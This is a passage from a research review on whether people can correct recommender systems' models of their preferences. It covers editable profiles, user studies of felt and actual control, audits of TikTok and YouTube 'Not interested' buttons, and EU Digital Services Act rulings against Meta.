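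Switching from the romance profile to the crime profile raised predicted ratings by an average of 0.07 stars, but the rise was about the same for all three genres, so the ranking barely changed. Crime films gained about 4 places out of 330 on average, which was not statistically significant, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The edit changed how generously the system predicted the person would rate films, but had little effect on which films it predicted they would prefer.

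The edit did change the model's internal representation of the user. Mamie and van den Bergh pushed that representation further from romance towards crime by adding numbers inside the network. The probability that a separate classifier gave to crime when reading the representation rose from 6% to nearly 100%, but the crime films' average position moved by at most 0.2 places.

The researchers trace the failure to the training task. Every example was a film that someone had chosen to watch and review, so the training data never paired a person with a film that didn't suit them. The model could predict ratings well by learning which people rate generously and which films get high ratings. When it had to pick a film that a person had liked from a list that also included 99 films they had never rated or reviewed, the profile model did little or no better than chance. A conventional recommender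 trained to rank items did much better, so the data contained information about personal taste. A written profile might therefore work with a different training task.

These findings cast doubt on the gains that Ramos and colleagues reported but do not directly contradict them. Ramos and colleagues edited 200 profiles and counted matching items in the top ten, whereas Mamie and van den Bergh compared three profiles of their own and classified the films differently.

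### How an edit affects everything else

A recommender can give a person's written profile more or less weight in relation to their history. The recommender of Penaloza and colleagues makes an embedding of each and combines them as

α × profile embedding + (1 − α) × history embedding

The system uses only the text when α is 1 and only the history when α is 0. To simulate a large correction, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each profile to swap the person's favourite and least favourite genres. They scored each genre's prominence in the top 20 from 0 to 1. In one version that used only the text, the former least favourite genre's score rose by 0.74 and the former favourite's fell by 0.47.

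Edits had less effect as α fell, but recommendations made without edits tended to be most accurate at an intermediate value. A platform that sets α for accuracy alone will therefore probably dilute people's edits with their history. The dilution is smaller if training has aligned the two kinds of embedding. Without this alignment, the gain and loss fell to 0.41 and 0.26 even when the system used only the text.

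The researchers also tested small edits. They picked a film ranked between 100th and 500th and replaced one sentence of the profile with a few words about the film's plot or themes. The film typically rose by tens of places. Changing one sentence clearly affected the ranking, but a film that climbs from 300th to 260th is still far too low for the person to see it.

An edit should also leave the person's other preferences alone. Öncel and colleagues had two language models check edits to clothes shoppers' profiles, and both judged that at least 98% of the edits kept the rest of the profile intact. But the models compared the profile text before and after the edit, not the recommendations. Changing even one word can alter the profile's embedding in ways that affect unrelated items.

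SteerEval provides some evidence about the recommendations themselves. Each list of 100 films included the one that the user watched next. For an edit about war films, the list contained 50 war films and 50 others. If the edit leaves the user's other tastes intact, the watched film should keep its rank within its own group of 50. In three of the four conditions, it moved by less than one place on average. When the edit asked for more of a topic and the film belonged to that topic, however, it fell from about 21st to between 24th and 25th. The paper treats all these changes as small, but a random order would put the film at 25.5 on average. In this condition, the system promoted the topic but lost most of its ability to predict which films on that topic the user would choose.

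### What simulated edits leave out

The edits in these tests are tidier than what people would probably write. Nearly all concern a single topic, which SteerEval names in the same words the researchers later use to judge the films. People may ask for several things at once, contradict themselves or want something no label describes. As examples, SteerEval gives requests for more intellectually stimulating films and for help watching no more than two films a week.

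The tests also can't show which requests people would make most often. This matters because requests to see less of something tend to work worse than requests to see more of it. *NevIR* notes that people seem to avoid negative wording in web searches, perhaps because they rarely need it or because they have learned that it doesn't work. Someone who has tried "no horror" and received more horror may likewise stop asking.

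The tests also don't measure whether anyone would be satisfied. A request for more war films counts as a success if war films rise in the recommendations, even if the person would hate those films. Studies in which people try a system themselves can test whether the results are any better. People have tried CTRL-Rec in such studies, as well as LACE, a recommender that shows them an editable list of concepts.

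The simulated person watches nothing between the two rankings, so the tests can't show whether an edit would still affect recommendations after the person watched five more horror trailers. SteerEval acknowledges that it did not measure persistence, or how much work it takes to read and edit a profile.

SteerEval also gives the recommender 50 films on the requested topic, so it does not test whether the recommender can retrieve them. Guo and colleagues group SteerEval and TEARS with studies of simulated edits and reranking, and contrast these with carrying an edit through every stage of a working recommender. Only tests on live feeds can show whether suppressing an interest still has an effect after all those stages.

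## Experiments in which people correct their own profiles

In simulated tests such as *SteerEval*, researchers decide what each edit asks for. A person who corrects their own profile has to notice what is wrong with it, describe what they want and judge whether the new recommendations are better. Researchers have studied all three steps with real participants, though often with only about 20 people in a single session.

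### What people find wrong with their profiles

People recognise most of what a system infers about them. In a study by Guo and colleagues, 393 people rated the interests that the system displayed for them and judged about 88.5% accurate. But a label can correctly describe what someone has watched and still be wrong about what they want. In a survey of thousands of video platform users, reported in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), over 80% said that a label written by a language model closely matched a group of videos they had watched, and only 71% had a strong interest in seeing more videos of that kind.

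Ruth's horror trailers are a typical case. In Guo and colleagues' study, people most often rejected an interest because they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it (41% of rejections). Another 29% of rejections concerned passing interests.

*Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-week study of written profiles on MovieLens, the film site whose ratings many of the simulated tests use. A language model summarised each person's recent interests, the films they had long enjoyed and the films they disliked. Of the study's 1,775 active users, 216 edited their summaries.

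The researchers checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries against the groups of film tags behind them and found 98% faithful. But many of the 26 editors who completed a survey thought the first version misrepresented their tastes. One explained that they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards. This person's ratings were an unreliable guide to what they liked, so summaries faithful to those ratings were unreliable too.

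The inferred dislikes needed the most correction. Users who edited their profiles removed or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences about films they disliked, but kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about films they had long enjoyed. In one example, the model had inferred a dislike of films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, and the user deleted the first two names. Such edits could help recommender systems, many of which have few recorded dislikes to learn from.

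### Correcting a list of research interests

In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could improve their recommendations by editing their profiles. Their system, LACE, can recommend research papers and represents each person by a short list of concepts, such as "passage retrieval".

LACE builds its list of concepts from papers associated with the person. It embeds every sentence in those papers and every concept in a large inventory, then selects the concepts closest to the sentences. To make each concept specific to the person, LACE assigns each sentence to the few concepts it fits best and averages the embeddings of the sentences under each concept. If one person's papers on passage retrieval are about legal documents and another's are about medical records, their averages for that concept will differ.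 LACE ranks new papers by comparing their sentences with these averages.

An edit changes the averages and therefore the ranking. If someone rejects a concept, LACE ignores the sentences assigned to it. If they rename one, LACE reassigns the sentences and recalculates the averages.

The averages contain information that the readable list lacks. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a version that ranked papers using only the concepts' own embeddings. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant items are nearer the top. On one dataset, the score fell from 29.4 to 12.7 without the averages. A person who reads their LACE profile therefore sees the concepts the system uses to organise their interests, but not everything it uses to rank papers.

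Twenty computer science researchers tried LACE and a simpler system for 20 to 25 minutes each. They used the two in random order and did not know which one the study proposed. Beforehand, they submitted papers or authors relevant to their research. A partly automatic method expanded these into sets of 20 to 25 papers, ensuring that some papers would be unwanted and give participants something to correct.

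With LACE, participants first fixed errors in the list of concepts. On average, each participant deleted about five concepts and added about one. LACE then produced recommendations, and participants saved the papers they wanted to read. To improve the recommendations, they could mark concepts as wanted or unwanted, or edit the list again. The simpler system ranked papers by their similarity to the starting set, and participants could only exclude papers from that set.

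| System | NDCG for the top five, first recommendations | After changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 50.9 | 74.8 | 23.9 |
| Simpler system | 48.3 | 67.5 | 19.2 |

Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The study is therefore good evidence that people can improve their recommendations within a session, but weak evidence that a readable profile works better than letting them remove items from their history.

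LACE's first recommendations already reflected the corrected list, so the gain of 23.9 measures the improvement after participants steered the system further. The researchers did not produce recommendations from the uncorrected list for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much fixing the errors helped. While steering, participants marked an average of 7.2 concepts as wanted or unwanted and wrote only 0.68 of their own.

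*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) tested a similar editable profile for search and also found that edits could improve the results. The test relied on two expert annotators working through 45 queries.

### Asking for films in ordinary language

A list of concepts has no obvious place for a request like "a film that feels like *Her* but isn't about AI." CTRL-Rec, which Carroll and colleagues proposed, handles such requests by adding a term to each item's ranking score for how well the item fits the request.

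CTRL-Rec uses embedding models to estimate how well a film fits a user's request. The models are trained to reproduce a language model's judgements, a technique called distillation, which avoids querying the language model about each of the roughly 87,000 films in the MovieLens catalogue. To produce the training examples, a language model first wrote requests that MovieLens users might make. These requests ranged from passing moods to standing rules and included aspirations, such as learning to appreciate an unfamiliar kind of film.

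Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated how well randomly chosen films fitted each request, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated each score by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, if it gave 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score would be 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4. This produces finer distinctions than whole-number ratings would.

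The researchers trained the embedding models on 220,000 such examples. Each new request then needs only one new embedding. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, they estimate that this method would be at least 100 million times more efficient than asking the language model directly.

They first used simulated users to test how far requests could move a person's recommendations. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make one person's top ten resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. A language model then wrote a request, compared the results with the target list and revised the request, for up to three rounds. The requests closed about 30% of the remaining gap when the two lists were initially similar, and up to about 45% when they were very different. These figures are probably optimistic for real users, who don't have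 a target list to check their results against.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant used two versions of the system for eight minutes each. One had only genre and decade filters, and the other also had a box for written requests. The researchers varied which version came first. Both versions drew on the participant's own Letterboxd ratings. Participants marked films they were interested in or had already watched, and rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

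| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Easy to control recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Needed a lot of effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The largest difference was in how well participants could express their preferences. This is unsurprising, because a text box lets people say far more than two filters do, even if the system responds badly. One participant said they knew the "vibe" they wanted but wouldn't have put it into a genre. The increases in control and satisfaction are more informative but less certain, because both had a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

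The difference in effort was not statistically significant, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. If the changes in people's effort ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a study this size would miss a true average rise of 1 point about half the time.

Participants also marked about the same share of films as interesting in both versions. Among films they had not already seen, they were interested in about 17% with requests (16 out of 95) and 16% without (14 out of 85). The request version showed them fewer films they had already seen, so the requests helped mainly by replacing familiar films with unfamiliar ones that were about as appealing. Several participants said they liked finding films they had never heard of.

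The study gave written requests a weight of 0.995. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as an interpolation between two rankings of the films, which suggests that the person's history had the remaining weight of 0.005. In a large catalogue, even this can matter. Suppose one film ranks 1st for the request and 40,001st for the person's history, while another ranks 150th for the request and 1st for history. Their combined ranks are:

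0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40,001 = 201.0

0.995 × 150 + 0.005 × 1 = 149.3

The system puts the film with the lower combined rank first, so it would recommend the one that fits the request slightly less well but suits the person's history much better. Users of a platform that gave history more weight might rate control less favourably than the participants in this study did.

### Help with finding the words

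Participants in the Letterboxd study could type whatever they liked, but people often struggle to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built custom feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds made by third parties. They based some feeds on participants' written descriptions and others on an interview that helped participants work out and express their preferences. Participants significantly preferred the interview-based feeds.

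This suggests that a correction can fail before it reaches the recommender, because the person has left out something important. If Ruth wrote "no horror", an interviewer could ask whether she meant to rule out ghost stories too. But she would have to answer more questions, and she may not want to do that every time her feed goes wrong.

Another approach is to let people start with a rough request and improve it as they go. Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, also used language models to build custom Bluesky feeds. According to Carroll and colleagues, Malki's team concluded that people should be able to make small changes from within the feed, instead of having to set everything up separately. Ruth could then ask for no horror, notice that her ghost stories had disappeared and ask for them back. One Letterboxd participant instead began with a detailed request, then decided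 to leave it vague because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is a person's sense that they can influence what a system shows them. Actual control depends on whether the system is steerable, and people can have either kind without the other.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, used a clickable mock-up of a TikTok-style app to study how much control users felt they had. In 75-minute sessions, 19 participants tried features such as sliders for how much the app used their searches or their friends' activity, a setting for how quickly old behaviour stopped counting, and a control for mixing in random content. The mock-up had no working recommender, so the study could show which controls people found clear or appealing, but not whether the controls would work.

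Of the 19 participants, 12 said they had little control in the apps they already used. Most knew that likes, blocks and searches could affect their recommendations, but this did not make them feel in control. They felt more in control when an action had an immediate, visible effect. Platforms therefore have a reason to show the results of a correction at once. However, an immediate change makes a correction feel effective even if the change is unrelated to what the person asked for or disappears within a week.

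In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with an experimental social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked, which is a placebo effect. When the feed did not behave as they expected, people often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random. People who blame themselves for a broken control are unlikely to complain about it, so a platform can't safely treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its controls work.

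A related effect appears in forecasting. People often stop relying on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it still forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Restricting them to small adjustments made little difference. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more accurate, because they used the algorithm more. A little control can therefore help people if it persuades them to use a good system, but it might also persuade them to accept a preference model that is badly wrong about them.

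These findings affect how to read the Letterboxd results, in which satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.7 when participants could make written requests. The study did not include a third version with a sham text box, which would have reordered the films at random whatever people typed, so it is unclear how much of the 0.8-point rise came from the system acting on requests. That share would be only 0.2 points if participants had rated the sham version at 5.5, but all 0.8 points if they had rated it at 4.9.

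The recommendations changed to include fewer films that participants had already watched, but random films from a catalogue of 87,000 would also be mostly unfamiliar. Random films would probably interest people less, though, and the share that participants marked as interesting did not fall. Together with the simulated test, this makes it likely that CTRL-Rec responded to what people wrote. It is still unclear how much of the extra satisfaction came from that response.

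Sun and colleagues' study shows how easily usage data could mislead in the same way. The researchers kept the written summaries separate from the recommender, so editing a summary had no direct effect on the recommendations. Yet after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity, people who made one edit viewed more than three times as many films during the study as people who made none. They also gave films higher ratings on average. If the edits had fed into the recommender, a platform might have taken these differences as proof that the edits improved the recommender.

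The more likely explanation is that the people who chose to edit were more interested in the site at the time. Editing might also have encouraged people to explore, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The study can't separate these explanations because it did not assign people to groups at random. Group membership also accounted for only about 2% of the variation in viewing between individuals.

Satisfaction ratings can also understate how well a control works. If Ruth asks for hill-walking documentaries because she feels she ought to watch them, and they bore her, her rating will be low because of what she requested, even though the system did as she asked.

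### Measuring what a correction changes

Comparing a system's output before and after a correction avoids some of these problems. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested a political news recommender that showed participants the interests and political leanings it had inferred. They could ask for more articles on a topic or from a particular political position. Most people got less extreme news with this interface than with a traditional one, but some used it to get more extreme news. Many people who moved their feed from an extreme towards the centre also ended up seeing a narrower range of political views.

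The news moved in different directions for different people, which suggests that they had actual control. On average, the controls made the news less extreme, but someone who asked for more extreme articles and got them had also made a successful correction, so researchers need to know what each person intended.

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people a film recommender to use for 53 days. The system used federated learning, so it trained on each person's device and shared only model updates, not viewing history. Participants could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a more varied mix, and reject individual titles. They changed their settings 248 times and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, but no group used the system without the controls, so it is unclear whether the controls increased satisfaction.

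Participants clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people preferred personalisation, but the difference could be due to chance. The study covered only 1,867 recommendations. If half came from each setting and every click was independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The uncertainty is greater than that because many of the clicks came from the same few people.

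In a better test, Ruth would correct her profile, then rate a single list that mixed recommendations from the old and new profiles, without knowing which were which. Her pleasure at being able to correct her profile could then not bias her towards the new recommendations. The researchers could also record whether each item fitted her correction, to distinguish a correction that the system misunderstood from one that she regretted.

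Even this test would need a wider range of people than most of these studies had. Carroll and colleagues recruited their Letterboxd users through social media, university Slack channels and personal connections. Their average age was 27, and most watched three to five films a month. Twelve of Wu and colleagues' 19 participants were students, and several of the others worked in technology or design. People like these probably find it easier than most to describe their preferences or work out what a slider does.

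The sessions also differed from ordinary use. The Letterboxd participants received a $20 gift card and spent eight minutes with each version, with no task except finding good recommendations. At home, Ruth would have to find the control, decide that horror bothered her enough to use it, and remember to check the results. A half-hour session is also too short to test persistence.

Custom feeds may make longer studies easier. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed that shows each user posts about research papers from accounts they follow, newest first. The feed attracted over 1,000 daily users without advertising or payment. It was not a test of corrections, but Greenwood and Garg point out that researchers could use such feeds to run randomised experiments without a platform's cooperation. Researchers could add an editable profile to a feed, give some users a working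 control and others a delayed one, and follow both groups for months.

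## Independent audits of platform controls, and what European law requires

Researchers can also test controls on platforms that don't cooperate. In a sock-puppet audit, they create accounts, run them with scripts and record what the platform shows. Scripts behave consistently, so researchers can compare two accounts that differ only in whether the script presses "Not interested". Because scripts have no tastes, an audit can show whether a correction changes a feed, but not whether anyone would like the new feed better.

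### Rejecting a topic on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited TikTok's main feed, the For You page. Earlier audits had mostly used TikTok's website, but about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, so Kaplan and colleagues ran the app on simulated Android phones.

A fair comparison needs accounts with the same history. Two new accounts that run the same script soon have different histories, because TikTok shows them different videos. The researchers solved this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched and skipped, altered it so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sent it again. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. The next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each clone contained about as much cooking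 as the original account's, and far more than those for accounts with no history.

Each run of the main experiment covered one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and had three phases of 200 videos:

1. One account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds.
2. Four clones of that account rejected the topic. Two skipped every video, and two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
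3. One account from each pair went on rejecting the topic, and the other went back to watching it.

The researchers did five runs for each of the three topics. TikTok responded quickly to the interests the accounts showed in the first phase. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, they made up 8.5% of the feed for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other two topics.

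A separate test with clones of a cooking account measures the effect of rejection most clearly. Two clones received each treatment, and each clone was shown 200 videos.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by nearly half, and pressing the button cut it by 84%, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no personalised history. The true shares were probably somewhat higher for all three groups, because the language model that classified the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when checked against human judgements.

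The button's advantage was less consistent in the fifteen main runs. In ten of them, accounts that pressed it saw significantly fewer videos on the topic than accounts that skipped (three runs each for cooking and fitness, and four for sports betting). In the other five, skipping worked about as well. The accounts that pressed the button had also watched the videos they were rejecting, so the button had to outweigh a sign of interest. Ruth could therefore probably clear most of the horror from a TikTok feed, but she would first have to find the button, which is in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

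### When a rejected topic returns

The third phase tested for relapse. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching the topic received significantly more of it than the clone that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
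| All topics | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

The button seems to give more lasting protection than skipping, but fifteen runs are too few to be sure. If the results were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The differences between topics are even less certain. TikTok restricts some gambling content, which might explain why sports betting returned less often, but the difference between two relapses in five runs and five in five could also be due to chance.

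The ten runs that didn't relapse after "Not interested" are weaker evidence of persistence than they may appear. The researchers counted a relapse only when they had 99% confidence in it. If the account that kept pressing the button saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other account had to see at least 25, more than twice as many, to count as a relapse. An account that has successfully rejected a topic also sees few videos about it, so it has few chances to show renewed interest. Some of these accounts might have relapsed if the third phase had been longer.

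A relapse can also be the right response. The accounts that relapsed had gone back to watching every video on the topic that appeared. A person who did that might well have changed their mind, and a system that treats a correction as evidence should then revise its estimate. Ruth watching one more trailer with her nephew would be a much weaker sign, and the audit did not test anything that slight. The relapses do show that later viewing can override "Not interested" on TikTok, so it does not work as a standing instruction.

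Real users' feeds may respond differently. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the scripted accounts didn't take up a new interest while they rejected the old one. If Ruth started watching hill-walking videos, TikTok would have something to show her instead of horror. But she might have years of viewing history, and she would probably reject horror less consistently than a script does. The audit also left out TikTok's other controls, such as keyword filters and the option to refresh the feed.

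### Two audits of YouTube that seem to disagree

Two 2022 audits of YouTube disagreed about how well buttons of this kind work. One found that "Not interested" had little effect, and the other found that it removed most videos on a topic from the home page.

The first audit, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used volunteers instead of scripts. This report for Mozilla studied 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos for most of them. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined what the button did. The button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups and sent nothing in a placebo group.

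The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Tubefilter published the rates, and Mozilla calculated how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented compared with the placebo.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
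|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The research assistants mostly judged pairs that the researchers had selected to include many likely matches, so the 39% is not the share of people's recommendations that were bad. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter with the detailed results, estimates that the rate in the placebo group was about 2.3% across all pairs. If "Not interested" prevented 11% of those too, the rate would fall to about 2.0%, a change few people would notice.

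Even the most specific instruction, "Don't recommend channel", did not always work. It reduced the share of later recommendations that came from the rejected video's channel to 0.1%, from 0.4% in the placebo group, but someone who presses that button would expect none. A few people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

Mozilla also compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later. The effect of the feedback did not change significantly over time, so the buttons' small effect seems to have lasted. Bad recommendations became less common over time, perhaps because YouTube gradually discounts old interests or because the popular videos had changed. But some participants thought unwanted videos came back. "Eventually it always comes back," one said.

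The second audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), used scripts to run 140 accounts in August 2022, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page before and after.

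"Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the recommendations on the topic. Antitheist videos fell from 42% of recommendations to 2%, but videos from the political left fell only from 28% to 10%. Each single-topic percentage is rough because it comes from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts. Deleting videos from the watch history removed an average of 77%, but this was drastic, since 40 deletions would erase practically everything the account had watched. "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. When accounts only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by an average of 32%, though not significantly.

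### Why the results differ

The number of presses probably explains much of the gap. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, about 6,100 participants rejected at least one video, and they rejected about five each on average, not necessarily on the same topic. The scripts in the second audit made up to 40 presses in a row, all against one topic. If each press removed 11% of the remaining unwanted recommendations, 18 presses would remove 88% of the original total (1 − 0.89¹⁸). Real presses are unlikely to have such a constant effect, but the example shows how repeated presses can add up to a large reduction even when a single press does little.

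Mozilla's volunteers also went on using YouTube as usual between presses, and some probably watched more videos like the ones they had rejected. The scripts watched nothing else while they pressed "Not interested". Their presses also had to counteract a history of only 40 videos, while a regular user may have thousands.

The two audits also measured different outcomes. Mozilla checked whether a recommendation resembled a particular rejected video, and included the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays. Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested had a significant effect on those recommendations, and their figure of 88% covers only the home page. Mozilla also found that feedback had less effect beside a playing video. If Ruth opens a horror trailer, YouTube will probably suggest more horror next to it, whatever she has rejected before.

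It is harder to explain why the two audits ranked the buttons differently. "Don't recommend channel" came first in Mozilla's study but well behind "Not interested" in the scripted audit. A partial explanation is that blocking a channel removes the many closely similar videos that come from it, but not a whole topic, which usually spans many channels. In the scripted audit, most of what remained after the accounts had blocked channels came from channels they had not blocked. However, this does not explain why blocking a channel still worked best when Mozilla counted only similar videos from other channels.

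YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, spokesperson Elena Hernandez said viewers could block a video or a channel, but that the controls did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. 9to5Google also quoted YouTube's complaint that the report did not consider how YouTube's systems work.

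The reply has some merit. Mozilla acknowledged that a single rejection may not justify suppressing every later video on the subject, and that what people watch afterwards may be a good reason to recommend similar videos. But Mozilla argued that people should be able to rely on these buttons because YouTube offered no other way to prevent unwanted recommendations. The worry about echo chambers is also much more relevant to politics than to horror trailers. And the scripted audit suggests that pressing "Not interested" often enough can remove most of a topic, even a political one, from YouTube's home page.

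### What users thought of the buttons

Both teams also surveyed people. Mozilla questioned more than 2,700 participants, and 39.3% saw no effect from the controls, according to *Mozilla*, a Slashdot post about the study. Although this was a minority, Mozilla wrote in its summary that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations at all.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to represent American users by age and gender. The usage figures in the table cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations. The effectiveness ratings come only from people who had also used the button to remove those recommendations.

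| Button | Had heard of it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

Of these four controls, people had most often heard of the one they rated least effective. They rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, which fits Mozilla's results better than those of the scripted audit. They may have rated it highest because it is easier to check whether a blocked channel has returned than to notice that a topic has become less common.

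Mozilla's extension also showed that design affects how much feedback people give. Its button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. Among all but the heaviest users of feedback, people with the button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for people without it.

### How long an audit stays valid

The YouTube audits are now four years old, and platforms can change their recommenders at any time. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated parts of earlier TikTok audits to test how well such findings hold up (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier audits had found that following an account affected the feed most, but in the new tests, how long an account watched a video had the strongest effect. Two accounts that behaved identically also saw less similar videos, with about 10% similarity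 on one measure, down from 35% in an audit more than three years earlier.

TikTok's recommender may have changed, but the videos had also changed, and the original methods had flaws. In some earlier tests, for example, accounts had spent less time watching the videos that supposedly interested them than watching other videos. Mosnar and colleagues also found that they could reach completely different conclusions from the same data by choosing another measure of similarity. A single audit is therefore weak evidence of how a platform will treat corrections a few years later.

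Mosnar and colleagues also found that TikTok may not register everything a script does. They used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing records matched what the scripts had watched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

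If a platform never registers a press, auditors could wrongly conclude that its button does nothing. The replication did not test "Not interested", and unregistered presses can't explain the large reductions in the other two scripted audits. They also can't easily explain the lack of an effect on the recommendations beside playing videos on YouTube, because the same presses changed the home page. But auditors who find no effect at all should check the platform's records before concluding that the button does nothing.

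### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and any ways people can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let people switch between them directly where the content appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, so that version can't rely on a model of the person's preferences.

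These provisions let people avoid a preference model but give them no general right to correct it. On Instagram, Ruth can switch to a feed without profiling, such as a chronological one, but like a reset, this would remove the recommendations she wants along with the horror. The two articles don't create a general duty to offer a full reset either, as Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, notes in an essay on controls.

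A Dutch case tested whether a platform must keep a user's choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but returned people to the profiled one whenever they closed the app or moved to another section (AFP, *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline*, 2025). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to stop the automatic switch, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The court gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it did not. The order covered only users in the Netherlands (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

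According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*, the court held that a choice that doesn't persist defeats the DSA's purpose of giving people real autonomy and control. This reasoning is relevant to corrections in general. Someone who has to make the same choice every time they open an app may eventually give up, which DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls choice fatigue.

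Meta appealed and obtained a postponement, but Dutch users have been able to make a lasting choice since 1 January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for Bits of Freedom on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, as Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reported. Bits of Freedom then spent months using Meta's apps to check whether the company was following the orders, according to the group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026).

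The Dutch rulings came from preliminary proceedings, in which a court can order urgent measures without a full trial. They also concern a choice between feeds, which a platform can store as a simple setting. If "Not interested" lost its effect over time, a user could argue that this defeats the same purpose, but a court would first have to decide what the platform had promised when the user pressed the button.

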